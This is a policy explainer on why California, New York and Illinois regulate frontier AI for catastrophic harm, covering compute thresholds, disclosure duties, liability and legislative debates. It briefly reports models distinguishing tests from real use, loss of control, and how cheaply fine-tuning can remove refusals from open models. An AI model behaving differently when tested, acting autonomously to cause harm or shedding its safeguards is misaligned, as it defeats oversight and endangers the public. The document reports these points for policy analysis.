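# Why US States Regulate AI for Catastrophic Harm

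## What catastrophic-harm AI laws are

Catastrophic-harm AI laws are US state laws that place duties on the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, to prevent mass deaths or enormous property losses. California enacted one in September 2025, New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The three enacted laws define catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

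An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights. A company trains the model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it to adjust the weights. The same model can then write software, answer medical questions or power a chatbot, and most state AI law deals with these uses. The National Law Review's 2026 survey describes many such laws. Texas forbids companies to deploy AI with the intent of discriminating unlawfully against a protected class, or with the sole intent of making unlawful deepfakes. Colorado regulates software that makes consequential decisions about people, and California has an act on companion chatbots.

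Some AI laws regulate uses of AI that can hurt a particular person, such as a job applicant, someone whose face appears in a fake video, or a child talking to a chatbot. Catastrophic-harm laws regulate the model itself, often before anyone knows what customers will do with it. A legislator who wants to ban deepfakes can bring victims to a hearing, but one who proposed a catastrophic-harm law in 2024 had to rely mostly on what experts expected to happen.

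Some statutes and bills cover both catastrophic harm and other AI risks. Connecticut's 2026 AI act combines whistleblower protection for employees of large frontier developers with rules on chatbots, hiring software and synthetic content. Illinois state Representative Daniel Didech's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish safety plans.

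### Frontier models and the compute threshold

Lawmakers chose to single out the most powerful models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. California's 2025 law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is a single step, such as multiplying two numbers, and training compute is the total number of operations. The total includes later rounds of training, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition.

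The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A machine that does a million billion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach that many operations, so developers use many machines at once. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) included rules for operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would cross the 10^26 threshold in about eleven and a half days.

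Training compute is a convenient but imperfect proxy for danger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, points to a link between training compute and scores on standard tests of ability. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. But a model trained with less compute may also be dangerous. California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

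The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, used Epoch AI's estimates in *Toward a Federal Framework* to count three models above the threshold as of May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. It counted around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Three is probably too low, because the list includes no models from Anthropic or Google, which are among the leading developers, and outsiders have to estimate compute when a company does not publish it. The estimates also vary. Epoch AI has separately listed 33 models at or above 10^25, compared with about 18 in the CSIS count.

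In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring put the current number of models above the 10^26 threshold at "a handful" and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If those projections hold, either the threshold, which now covers a few companies, will need to rise, or regulators will have many more models to deal with.

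A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. In California and New York, the civil penalties for breaking these transparency and reporting rules also apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers face few consequences for breaking them.

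### Why a state may legislate for public safety

US states can pass safety laws without permission from Congress. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the states a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. States use this power to set building codes and license doctors. They can also use it before anyone is injured, as when they apply fire codes to buildings that have never burned.

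In SB 1047, California's lawmakers briefly declared that state government "has an essential role to play" in securing the benefits of AI while avoiding its most severe risks. They were asserting responsibility more than making a legal argument, but a legislature seldom needs a longer justification when it uses its ordinary safety powers.

The federal Constitution limits how states can regulate AI. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over the state's general AI law, citing free speech, due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. Within weeks the two sides agreed to pause the case, and Colorado replaced the law in May, so other states learned little from the case. The trade argument could matter for frontier models because developers offer them nationwide. Crowell & Moring read the three catastrophic-harm laws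 as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use.

New York's legislators limited their act to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, suggests that this limit may help the act withstand legal challenges. The limit probably excludes few models, since popular models are available in New York. Congress could also override these state laws with a federal one, which is called preemption.

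### Disclosure, conduct rules and liability

A state can try to prevent a catastrophe by making a company disclose what it knows, by requiring or forbidding certain conduct, or by making the company pay after harm occurs.

SB 1047 combined all of them. A developer would have had to publish a redacted safety protocol and build in the ability to shut its model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. This was the bill's term for disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. If a violation caused injury or property damage, California's Attorney General could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first penalty could have been as much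 as $10 million.

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, and no official decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A large developer writes its own framework, including which test results would count as a warning and what precautions it would then take. When it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

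The one important conduct rule in SB 53 is that a large developer must follow the framework it has published. The company chooses what to promise in the framework, and the state can enforce it. The rule's usefulness depends on how demanding the promises are, and a company that fears a penalty has some reason to promise less. The penalty is modest, at no more than $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every thirteen minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on the quarterly figure of nearly $10 billion in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

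New York and Illinois built on California's approach. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer must also file a statement of its ownership and contact details before operating a frontier model in the state, which is more like registering a business than obtaining a safety licence. Illinois requires a similar filing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028 to check whether they kept to their frameworks.

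None of the enacted laws lets victims of a catastrophe sue under the act itself. They would have to use ordinary injury law, which California has separately strengthened by barring defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Liability works less well when the harm is very large. A developer with annual revenue just over $500 million whose model caused just over $1 billion of damage would owe about two years' revenue, and victims might never collect. A company that cannot pay for the worst outcome also has less reason to spend money avoiding it.

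Lawmakers can also limit developers' liability in exchange for disclosure. Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham proposed this in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

Lawmakers have to prove more to justify blocking a model's release than to justify requiring disclosure. They can justify disclosure by showing that the public lacks information about a plausible danger, but blocking a release requires some way of judging that a particular model is too dangerous. CSIS noted that the most demanding state proposals failed while the more modest ones became law.

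| Law | Main dates | Status in December 2026 | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Conduct rules |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Disclosure with audits |

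### Where lawmakers record their reasons

Legislators vote for many reasons, including party loyalty, donor pressure and favours owed to colleagues, and no official document records them all. Only their public justifications survive, and some are more revealing than others.

Legislative findings, the opening statements in a statute that explain why the legislature acted, carry the most formal weight because both chambers vote on them. They are the closest thing to a collective reason for the law. But drafters copy findings from other states' bills. New York's findings follow California's so closely that they list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers. One Illinois bill repeats passages from California's SB 53, and another borrows from California's SB 1047 but omits the reference to wildfires.

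Differences from the copied text can be more informative. California's lawmakers named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as their concerns, whereas New York's mentioned only "catastrophic risks". The Illinois act has no findings, so readers have to look elsewhere for its purpose.

A committee analysis is a staff report that members receive before they vote. It is good evidence of what information they were given, but weaker evidence of what persuaded them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of SB 1047, opens with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies that loss of control over AI could end in human extinction. Staff chose that opening, and members who read it could have voted for the bill for other reasons.

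The Senate floor analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three outside groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Some of the reasoning behind the bill may therefore have come to legislators from advocates.

In New York, bills are accompanied by sponsors' memoranda, which sponsors use to argue for passage. The memoranda show which arguments a sponsor thought would win votes, and they are likely to leave out inconvenient evidence. Floor debate is less polished. Opponents can ask what a phrase means or whether the harm has ever happened, and the sponsor has to answer on the record. But a speech represents only the speaker's views, and many members vote without speaking.

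Governors give reasons when they sign or veto bills. They write these messages for a political audience, but later events sometimes indicate whether the stated reasons were sincere. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). There is good reason to think she was sincere, because she had already negotiated changes with legislators, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law.

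Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 even though he agreed with its author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

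## California's 2024 bill and the case for acting before a disaster

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He had published an outline the previous September to invite criticism, but received little until spring 2024. Three groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, the youth movement Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sister organisation of a research nonprofit. As far as Wiener knew, no existing model was large enough for the bill to cover, and much of that year's argument was about whether legislators should regulate models that nobody had built yet.

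### The harms the bill counted

The final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, defined a critical harm as any of the following, if a covered model caused it or "materially enabled" it:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- A model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, and the attacks cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
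- A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.
- Some other grave harm to public safety and security occurs, of comparable severity to those above.

The bill set no number for "mass casualties". Its weapons clause counted only casualties, so a radiological attack that closed a port for a year without killing many people would have been covered only if it qualified under the catch-all. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, asked for the weapons clause to count property damage too. It also wanted to drop the $500 million threshold for the other harms, because a developer could hardly estimate dollar damage from early tests. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier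 Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, described both requests, but the bill's final text adopted neither.

The catch-all clause is understandable in a law about AI systems that do not exist yet, since nobody can list every disaster in advance. But it is awkward for developers, who have to design tests for harms the law does not name.

The bill would not have held developers responsible for harm caused with information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion was based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already allow. The exclusion was hard to draft. An early version of the bill covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that this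 wording might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, since the maker could just as easily have used a knife. In June they narrowed the exclusion to information.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired that committee, said at its June 18 hearing that nobody had objected directly to the list of harms, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). People disagreed instead about whether such harms were coming and who should be held responsible for them.

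### What developers would have had to do

The bill used the 10^26 threshold, but only for models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that much fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new model. After a smaller change, the original developer could still have been held responsible for the result.

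Before training a model, a developer had to put protections in place against its theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. The developer also had to be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. SB 53 left out the shutdown duty, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2025, but the idea returned in 2026.

The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, how the tests accounted for later modifications to the model, and when the developer would shut the model down.

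Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. It would also have had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer would have judged whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and could not have released the model if it was. No official would have approved releases in advance, but the Attorney General could have challenged the developer's judgement in court.

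From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each company every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Companies would have had 72 hours to report incidents that raised the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request.

The standard throughout was "reasonable care". Courts would have had to consider the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

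### Wiener's argument

At the June hearing Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked Wiener what the harm would be in waiting until the risks were better known. He answered with data privacy and social media, where legislators had held back until the damage was done. That was one step in a longer argument, which he and the bill's other supporters made over several months:

1. The next generation of models may be able to cause critical harms, though existing models cannot. This was a forecast.
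2. Leading researchers and the companies themselves take the danger seriously. This was on the record.
3. The companies have promised to test for it, but they may not keep the promise. The promise was on the record, and the doubt was a forecast about how companies would behave.
4. Congress will not require the tests. This was a forecast from a long record of inaction.
5. Testing costs little compared with training. This was an estimate based on the models of 2024.
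6. Legislators who wait for a technology to do harm end up acting too late. This was a generalisation from a few cases.

The forecast about future models was based on the link between training compute and performance. Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations in training. He said tests of those models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had said new systems more capable than GPT-4 and Claude needed careful checking because it was "no longer obvious" that they would be unable to cause catastrophic harm.

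This is a good reason to test, but a weaker reason to expect a disaster. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and they acknowledged that models above the bill's threshold "may end up being completely harmless".

The expert warnings were much more alarming. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio also endorsed SB 1047.

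After that, nobody could easily dismiss the fear as eccentric. But the statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, and a legislator could not derive a threshold of 10^26 operations or $500 million from it. It was a stronger argument for doing something about AI risk than for this particular bill.

Supporters cited the companies' own words as evidence both of danger and that the bill's duties were feasible. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. Several developers made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Wiener said the bill required what the large developers already claimed to be doing. He wanted a law because nobody knew who would run those companies in five years, or what pressure they would be under to make a profit.

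Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told a second Assembly hearing on July 2 that Meta and Microsoft had disbanded their responsible-AI teams and that safety staff had been leaving OpenAI (transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action had argued in June that voluntary promises penalise the companies that keep them, because those companies fall behind their competitors.

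Wiener said that Congress had passed no significant technology law since the 1990s, apart from a measure on TikTok. He added that he would prefer a uniform federal law and accepted that it could override California's.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told the June hearing that testing a 2024 model for the hazards in question took a matter of weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. He said METR took no position on the bill. His estimate is at most a few percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, but it covers only testing, and the companies were worried about being sued.

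The example of social media probably did more than any estimate to make the case feel urgent. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told the July hearing that nobody had thought to ask Facebook, a decade earlier, whether it had tried to work out its effects on society. The comparison is decent evidence that legislators are slow to act on popular technologies, but it is poor evidence about catastrophes and doesn't show whether the danger from AI is real. Social media did its damage gradually and in public, so legislators could have stepped in at many points. They would have no such chance with a biological attack, which makes early action more valuable if the danger is real.

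### "Hypothetical risks"

Opponents disputed the forecast of catastrophic harm. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that industry leaders had publicly said the opposite. That was a fair answer to an industry group, but it showed only that the leaders were worried.

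At the July hearing, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the data company Databricks, said that the bill addressed "hypothetical risks" with tests that were also hypothetical. He proposed that California first fund research into how models work and publish credible benchmarks. Companies would then feel public pressure to do well on them, and the state could mandate the tests if companies still refused.

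Stoica added that nobody regulated cars in 1900. Wiener replied that huge numbers of people had died by the time the government regulated cars in the 1960s. Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked whether the state should wait for a catastrophe before regulating for safety.

Stoica's proposal to do the research first makes sense if dangerous models are many years away. Wiener thought the next generation of models might be dangerous, in which case the research could easily finish too late. In mid-2024, neither could show which timeline was right.

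### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, complaining of "regulatory uncertainty" and unworkable duties. An early version, for example, required developers to follow "industry best practices" when the industry had agreed on almost none. The coalition wanted the state to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its standards.

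The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff partly agreed. They called the early language "arguably overly vague" and were uneasy about how often it used the word "reasonable".

CalChamber also objected to a provision that required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. It called this a catch-22, because a company would need to train the model to test it. Senate staff answered that the coalition had misread the bill, and that a company that could not rule out the danger could still train the model with precautions. Assembly staff still found the provision confusing, and their June amendments removed it.

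Later amendments made "reasonable care" the general standard. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, defended it as the default in common law, which doesn't require anyone to prove that a product is safe or to prevent every harm.

The familiarity of the phrase "reasonable care" is a little misleading. Courts know what it means for a driver because they have decided so many cases about driving, but in 2024 they had no comparable body of cases about AI models that might help someone build a weapon. A careful developer would have learned more from the bill's list of factors for judging care, which included competitors' practices, though the list would have been less useful if all the competitors were careless.

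### Answering for strangers' misuse

Laura Bennett, speaking for CalChamber at the July hearing, said the bill was like requiring the maker of a powerful engine to certify that nobody could use it to build a dangerous car, and then holding the maker liable when somebody did. At the June hearing, a witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company said that an arsonist could use the same forecast that helps a landowner prevent a wildfire to choose which day to start one. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, similarly argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications and leave general-purpose technology alone.

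Wiener replied that the bill did not require a guarantee. He had rejected strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even after acting reasonably. He also answered Bennett's comparison by noting that the law imposes safety duties on carmakers as well as on bad drivers. Anyone injured by a model can already sue its developer under ordinary injury law, which has no $500 million threshold and does not limit lawsuits to the Attorney General.

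CalChamber exaggerated when it described the bill as requiring a guarantee, but Wiener also made the liability sound narrower than it was. He told both committees that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. The final text allowed penalties for far smaller harms and even for an imminent risk to public safety, and it also let the Attorney General seek a court order. Wiener told the June hearing that developers who had done their safety evaluations would be protected. Under the final text, good testing would have helped a developer in court but would not have ensured that it won.

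### Open models

A developer releases an open model by publishing its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. CalChamber argued that the shutdown duty would therefore discourage companies from releasing open models. In June Wiener accepted an amendment that limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Supporters wrote on a campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that developers could still release covered models openly after testing them for safety and making a reasonable judgement about the results.

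The amendment solved the shutdown problem but left a harder one. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection looked at how little effort this might take. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, which are short fragments of text, according to a leaked and possibly unreliable account. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training text.

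Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others could alter so cheaply. The final text still required developers to test for the risks of later modification. A company could probably have published a model that was harmless even without its safeguards, but not one that relied on them to prevent a critical harm. Open-model developers had good reason to think this burden fell mainly on them. The bill's supporters saw it as close to the bill's purpose, since misjudging a model's safety is most serious when nobody can recall the model.

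Stoica predicted that if SB 1047 passed, everyone would be using foreign open models within a year, probably from China. By his ranking, China already made three of the six best open models. In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese, but SB 1047 did not cause this, because it never became law.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in August that the bill would damage open development and academic research. Senate staff had earlier quoted Li in support of the bill, citing her remarks on how far universities lagged behind industry in resources. The bill proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, partly to close that gap, and even Chamber of Progress liked the idea.

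The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also registered its opposition at the July hearing, where the rules allowed its representative to state a position but not a reason. Other opponents feared that the bill would hurt start-ups or drive developers to other states. In response, Wiener pointed to the $100 million threshold and said that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it built its models.

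### The votes and the last amendments

The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly was warier. Joe Patterson, a Republican who sat on both committees, agreed that companies should test their models but worried that heavy penalties would drive investment away. Wiener repeatedly called the bill "light touch", but Patterson said that nobody else, whether they supported or opposed the bill, had described it to him that way.

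Wiener kept amending the bill. The June version would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to receive companies' certifications of compliance, which executives would have signed under penalty of perjury. Some opponents claimed that developers could go to prison over a model that misbehaved. Wiener called that claim a scare tactic, because perjury requires lying on purpose. The final text dropped the division and the perjury clause. Companies would instead have sent signed statements to the Attorney General, and a nine-member board would have approved changes to the compute threshold.

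The final text also lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk to "reasonable care" to avoid producing one that would. It dropped a rule requiring cloud companies and developers to publish their prices. But it was stricter on independent audits, making them compulsory from 2026 rather than 2028, the date set in the June amendments.

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and Fortune (2024) reported the vote that day as 41 to 9. Forty-one is the smallest possible majority in the 80-member Assembly, but members can add their votes after a bill passes, so the final margin may have been wider. The Senate approved the amended version on August 29 and sent it to Governor Newsom.

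## The veto and the demand for evidence, 2024 to 2025

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, but he accepted much of Wiener's case. In his veto message, he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted." He added that California might well need to act alone, especially if Congress did nothing.

He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, which he considered a poor guide to danger. It would have applied whether or not the models were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for trivial tasks. He also feared that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

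### Whether Newsom contradicted himself

Newsom did not define "trajectory analysis", but the phrase most naturally means a study of how quickly models are gaining abilities and where the trend leads. On that reading he was consistent, because such a forecast can justify acting before anyone is hurt, just as river measurements can justify raising a city's flood walls.

But elsewhere in the veto message, Newsom seemed to want more than a forecast of harm. He praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Nobody could have demonstrated in 2024 that AI would cause mass casualties, because it had not happened. A state that regulated only known risks would have to wait for a catastrophe before acting, which Newsom said it should not do.

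Newsom also objected both that the bill was too narrow, because small models can be dangerous, and that it was too broad, because it burdened trivial uses. Wiener complained about this tension in a statement on the California State Senate website, adding that Newsom had called the risks urgent while urging caution. The blogger thezvi, in *newsom vetoes sb 1047*, argued that the bill mainly required developers to write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing, which was hard to distinguish from what Newsom said he wanted. That is a fair point about the protocols, but the bill would also have forbidden some releases, and a governor could reasonably want stronger evidence for that.

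Newsom's interest in high-risk settings also fits catastrophic misuse poorly, because the danger comes from what the model can do. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon may be at home.

Newsom's position is consistent only if evidence includes forecasts as well as harm that has already happened. He left academics to settle what counts as evidence. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models.

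### The working group's answer

Li led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and finished the report in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but it settled a point Newsom had left unclear by stating that evidence-based policymaking is "not limited to data and observations of realized harms".

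They also accepted as evidence comparisons with past technologies, computer simulations, theoretical predictions and adversarial tests, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. They argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

Comparing AI to a bomb makes the case for AI forecasts look stronger than it is. Physicists can predict what a bomb will do because they have a well-tested theory of how it works, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI models. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that the science of testing AI was immature, and gave that as their reason for interpreting evidence broadly. A broad interpretation is sensible when a decision cannot wait for better evidence, but legislators still have to decide how much weight to give a simulation compared with a recorded injury.

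### The evidence dilemma

The working group took its account of the problem from the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had requested at a summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chaired the review, which was published in January 2025. The report described an "evidence dilemma": rules based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make the harm impossible to prevent if AI abilities leap suddenly.

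In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) added that premature rules can be harmful and that governments may entrench policies that don't work. They also explained why evidence comes slowly. The best models improve from month to month, while major laws take years. Developers keep much of what they know private. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Waiting will not by itself solve some of these problems.

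*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) traces this dilemma to David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, in which early action is easy but uncertain, while delay makes the risks clearer and the remedy more expensive. Collingridge was writing about technologies that become harder to change as society depends on them more. A catastrophe could happen before society becomes that dependent, while legislators are still gathering evidence.

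### Marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, which is the risk with a model minus the risk without it. SB 1047 had done this in its exclusion for publicly available information. The difference should be measured in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

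Researchers can estimate marginal risk by breaking a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. This works less well for loss of control, because there is no AI-free baseline to subtract.

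Even for misuse, it matters a great deal whether the baseline includes existing AI models. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comparing each new model with existing ones could allow the total risk to grow exponentially. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10 percent over the one before, each increase would look small, but together they would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

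*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still measure marginal risk against different baselines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations of open models still do not systematically compare the models with existing tools. Legislatures are right to ask about marginal risk, but one that demanded a reliable figure before acting could wait a long time.

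### Tobacco, oil and the internet

The working group used three historical cases to argue that governments should act early and make companies disclose what they know. Each case supports part of that argument.

**Tobacco.** In the 1950s, researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Cigarette companies confirmed the danger in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on packets, and weak federal law displaced tougher state efforts. Lawsuits eventually made the companies' documents public, and a 1998 settlement cost the industry an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

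The tobacco case is good evidence that companies with private knowledge of a danger may hide it, and that legislators should not rely on them to volunteer it, but it does little to show that AI will cause a catastrophe. Smokers were already dying in the 1950s, and researchers could count the deaths, so the tobacco companies were hiding evidence of a present harm. Evidence of catastrophic harm from AI was missing partly because the harm would come later, if at all.

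Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison unfair, since AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. Bommasani and colleagues replied in the final text that they did not mean to suggest AI companies had the same motives. But a company can be open about its tests while they cost little and the results are reassuring, and become less open when that changes.

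A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 an adviser warned an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet playing down the risk.

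Oil is closer to the AI case than tobacco, because the evidence of harm was a forecast and the forecast was good. The British government also weighed that forecast against the cost of acting. Its Stern Review estimated that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5 percent of world output a year, and perhaps 20 percent, while cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent. But climate scientists had physical laws and long temperature records to work from. AI researchers can extrapolate test scores, but they have no comparably reliable way to turn a score into a probability of mass death.

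The internet's early designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were warning about weak security by 1976. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of the network's machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and they became harder to fix as businesses and the public came online.

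This shows that early design choices can last for decades and that a court can punish an offender without fixing the technology, but not that legislators in the 1970s would have known what to require. The US government was paying for the network and could have asked for a safer design directly, which is easier than regulating private companies. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers lose 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP each year, but they do not say what share of that loss better early security would have prevented.

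All three cases involve governments that acted too late, and readers would learn more if the cases also included governments that acted too early. Some commenters complained that the draft left out policy failures. *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that early attempts to regulate online activity sometimes overreached. The working group added brief accounts of rules that had worked, including the federal requirement for seat belts in new cars from 1968. Seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year.

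### Laws that produce evidence

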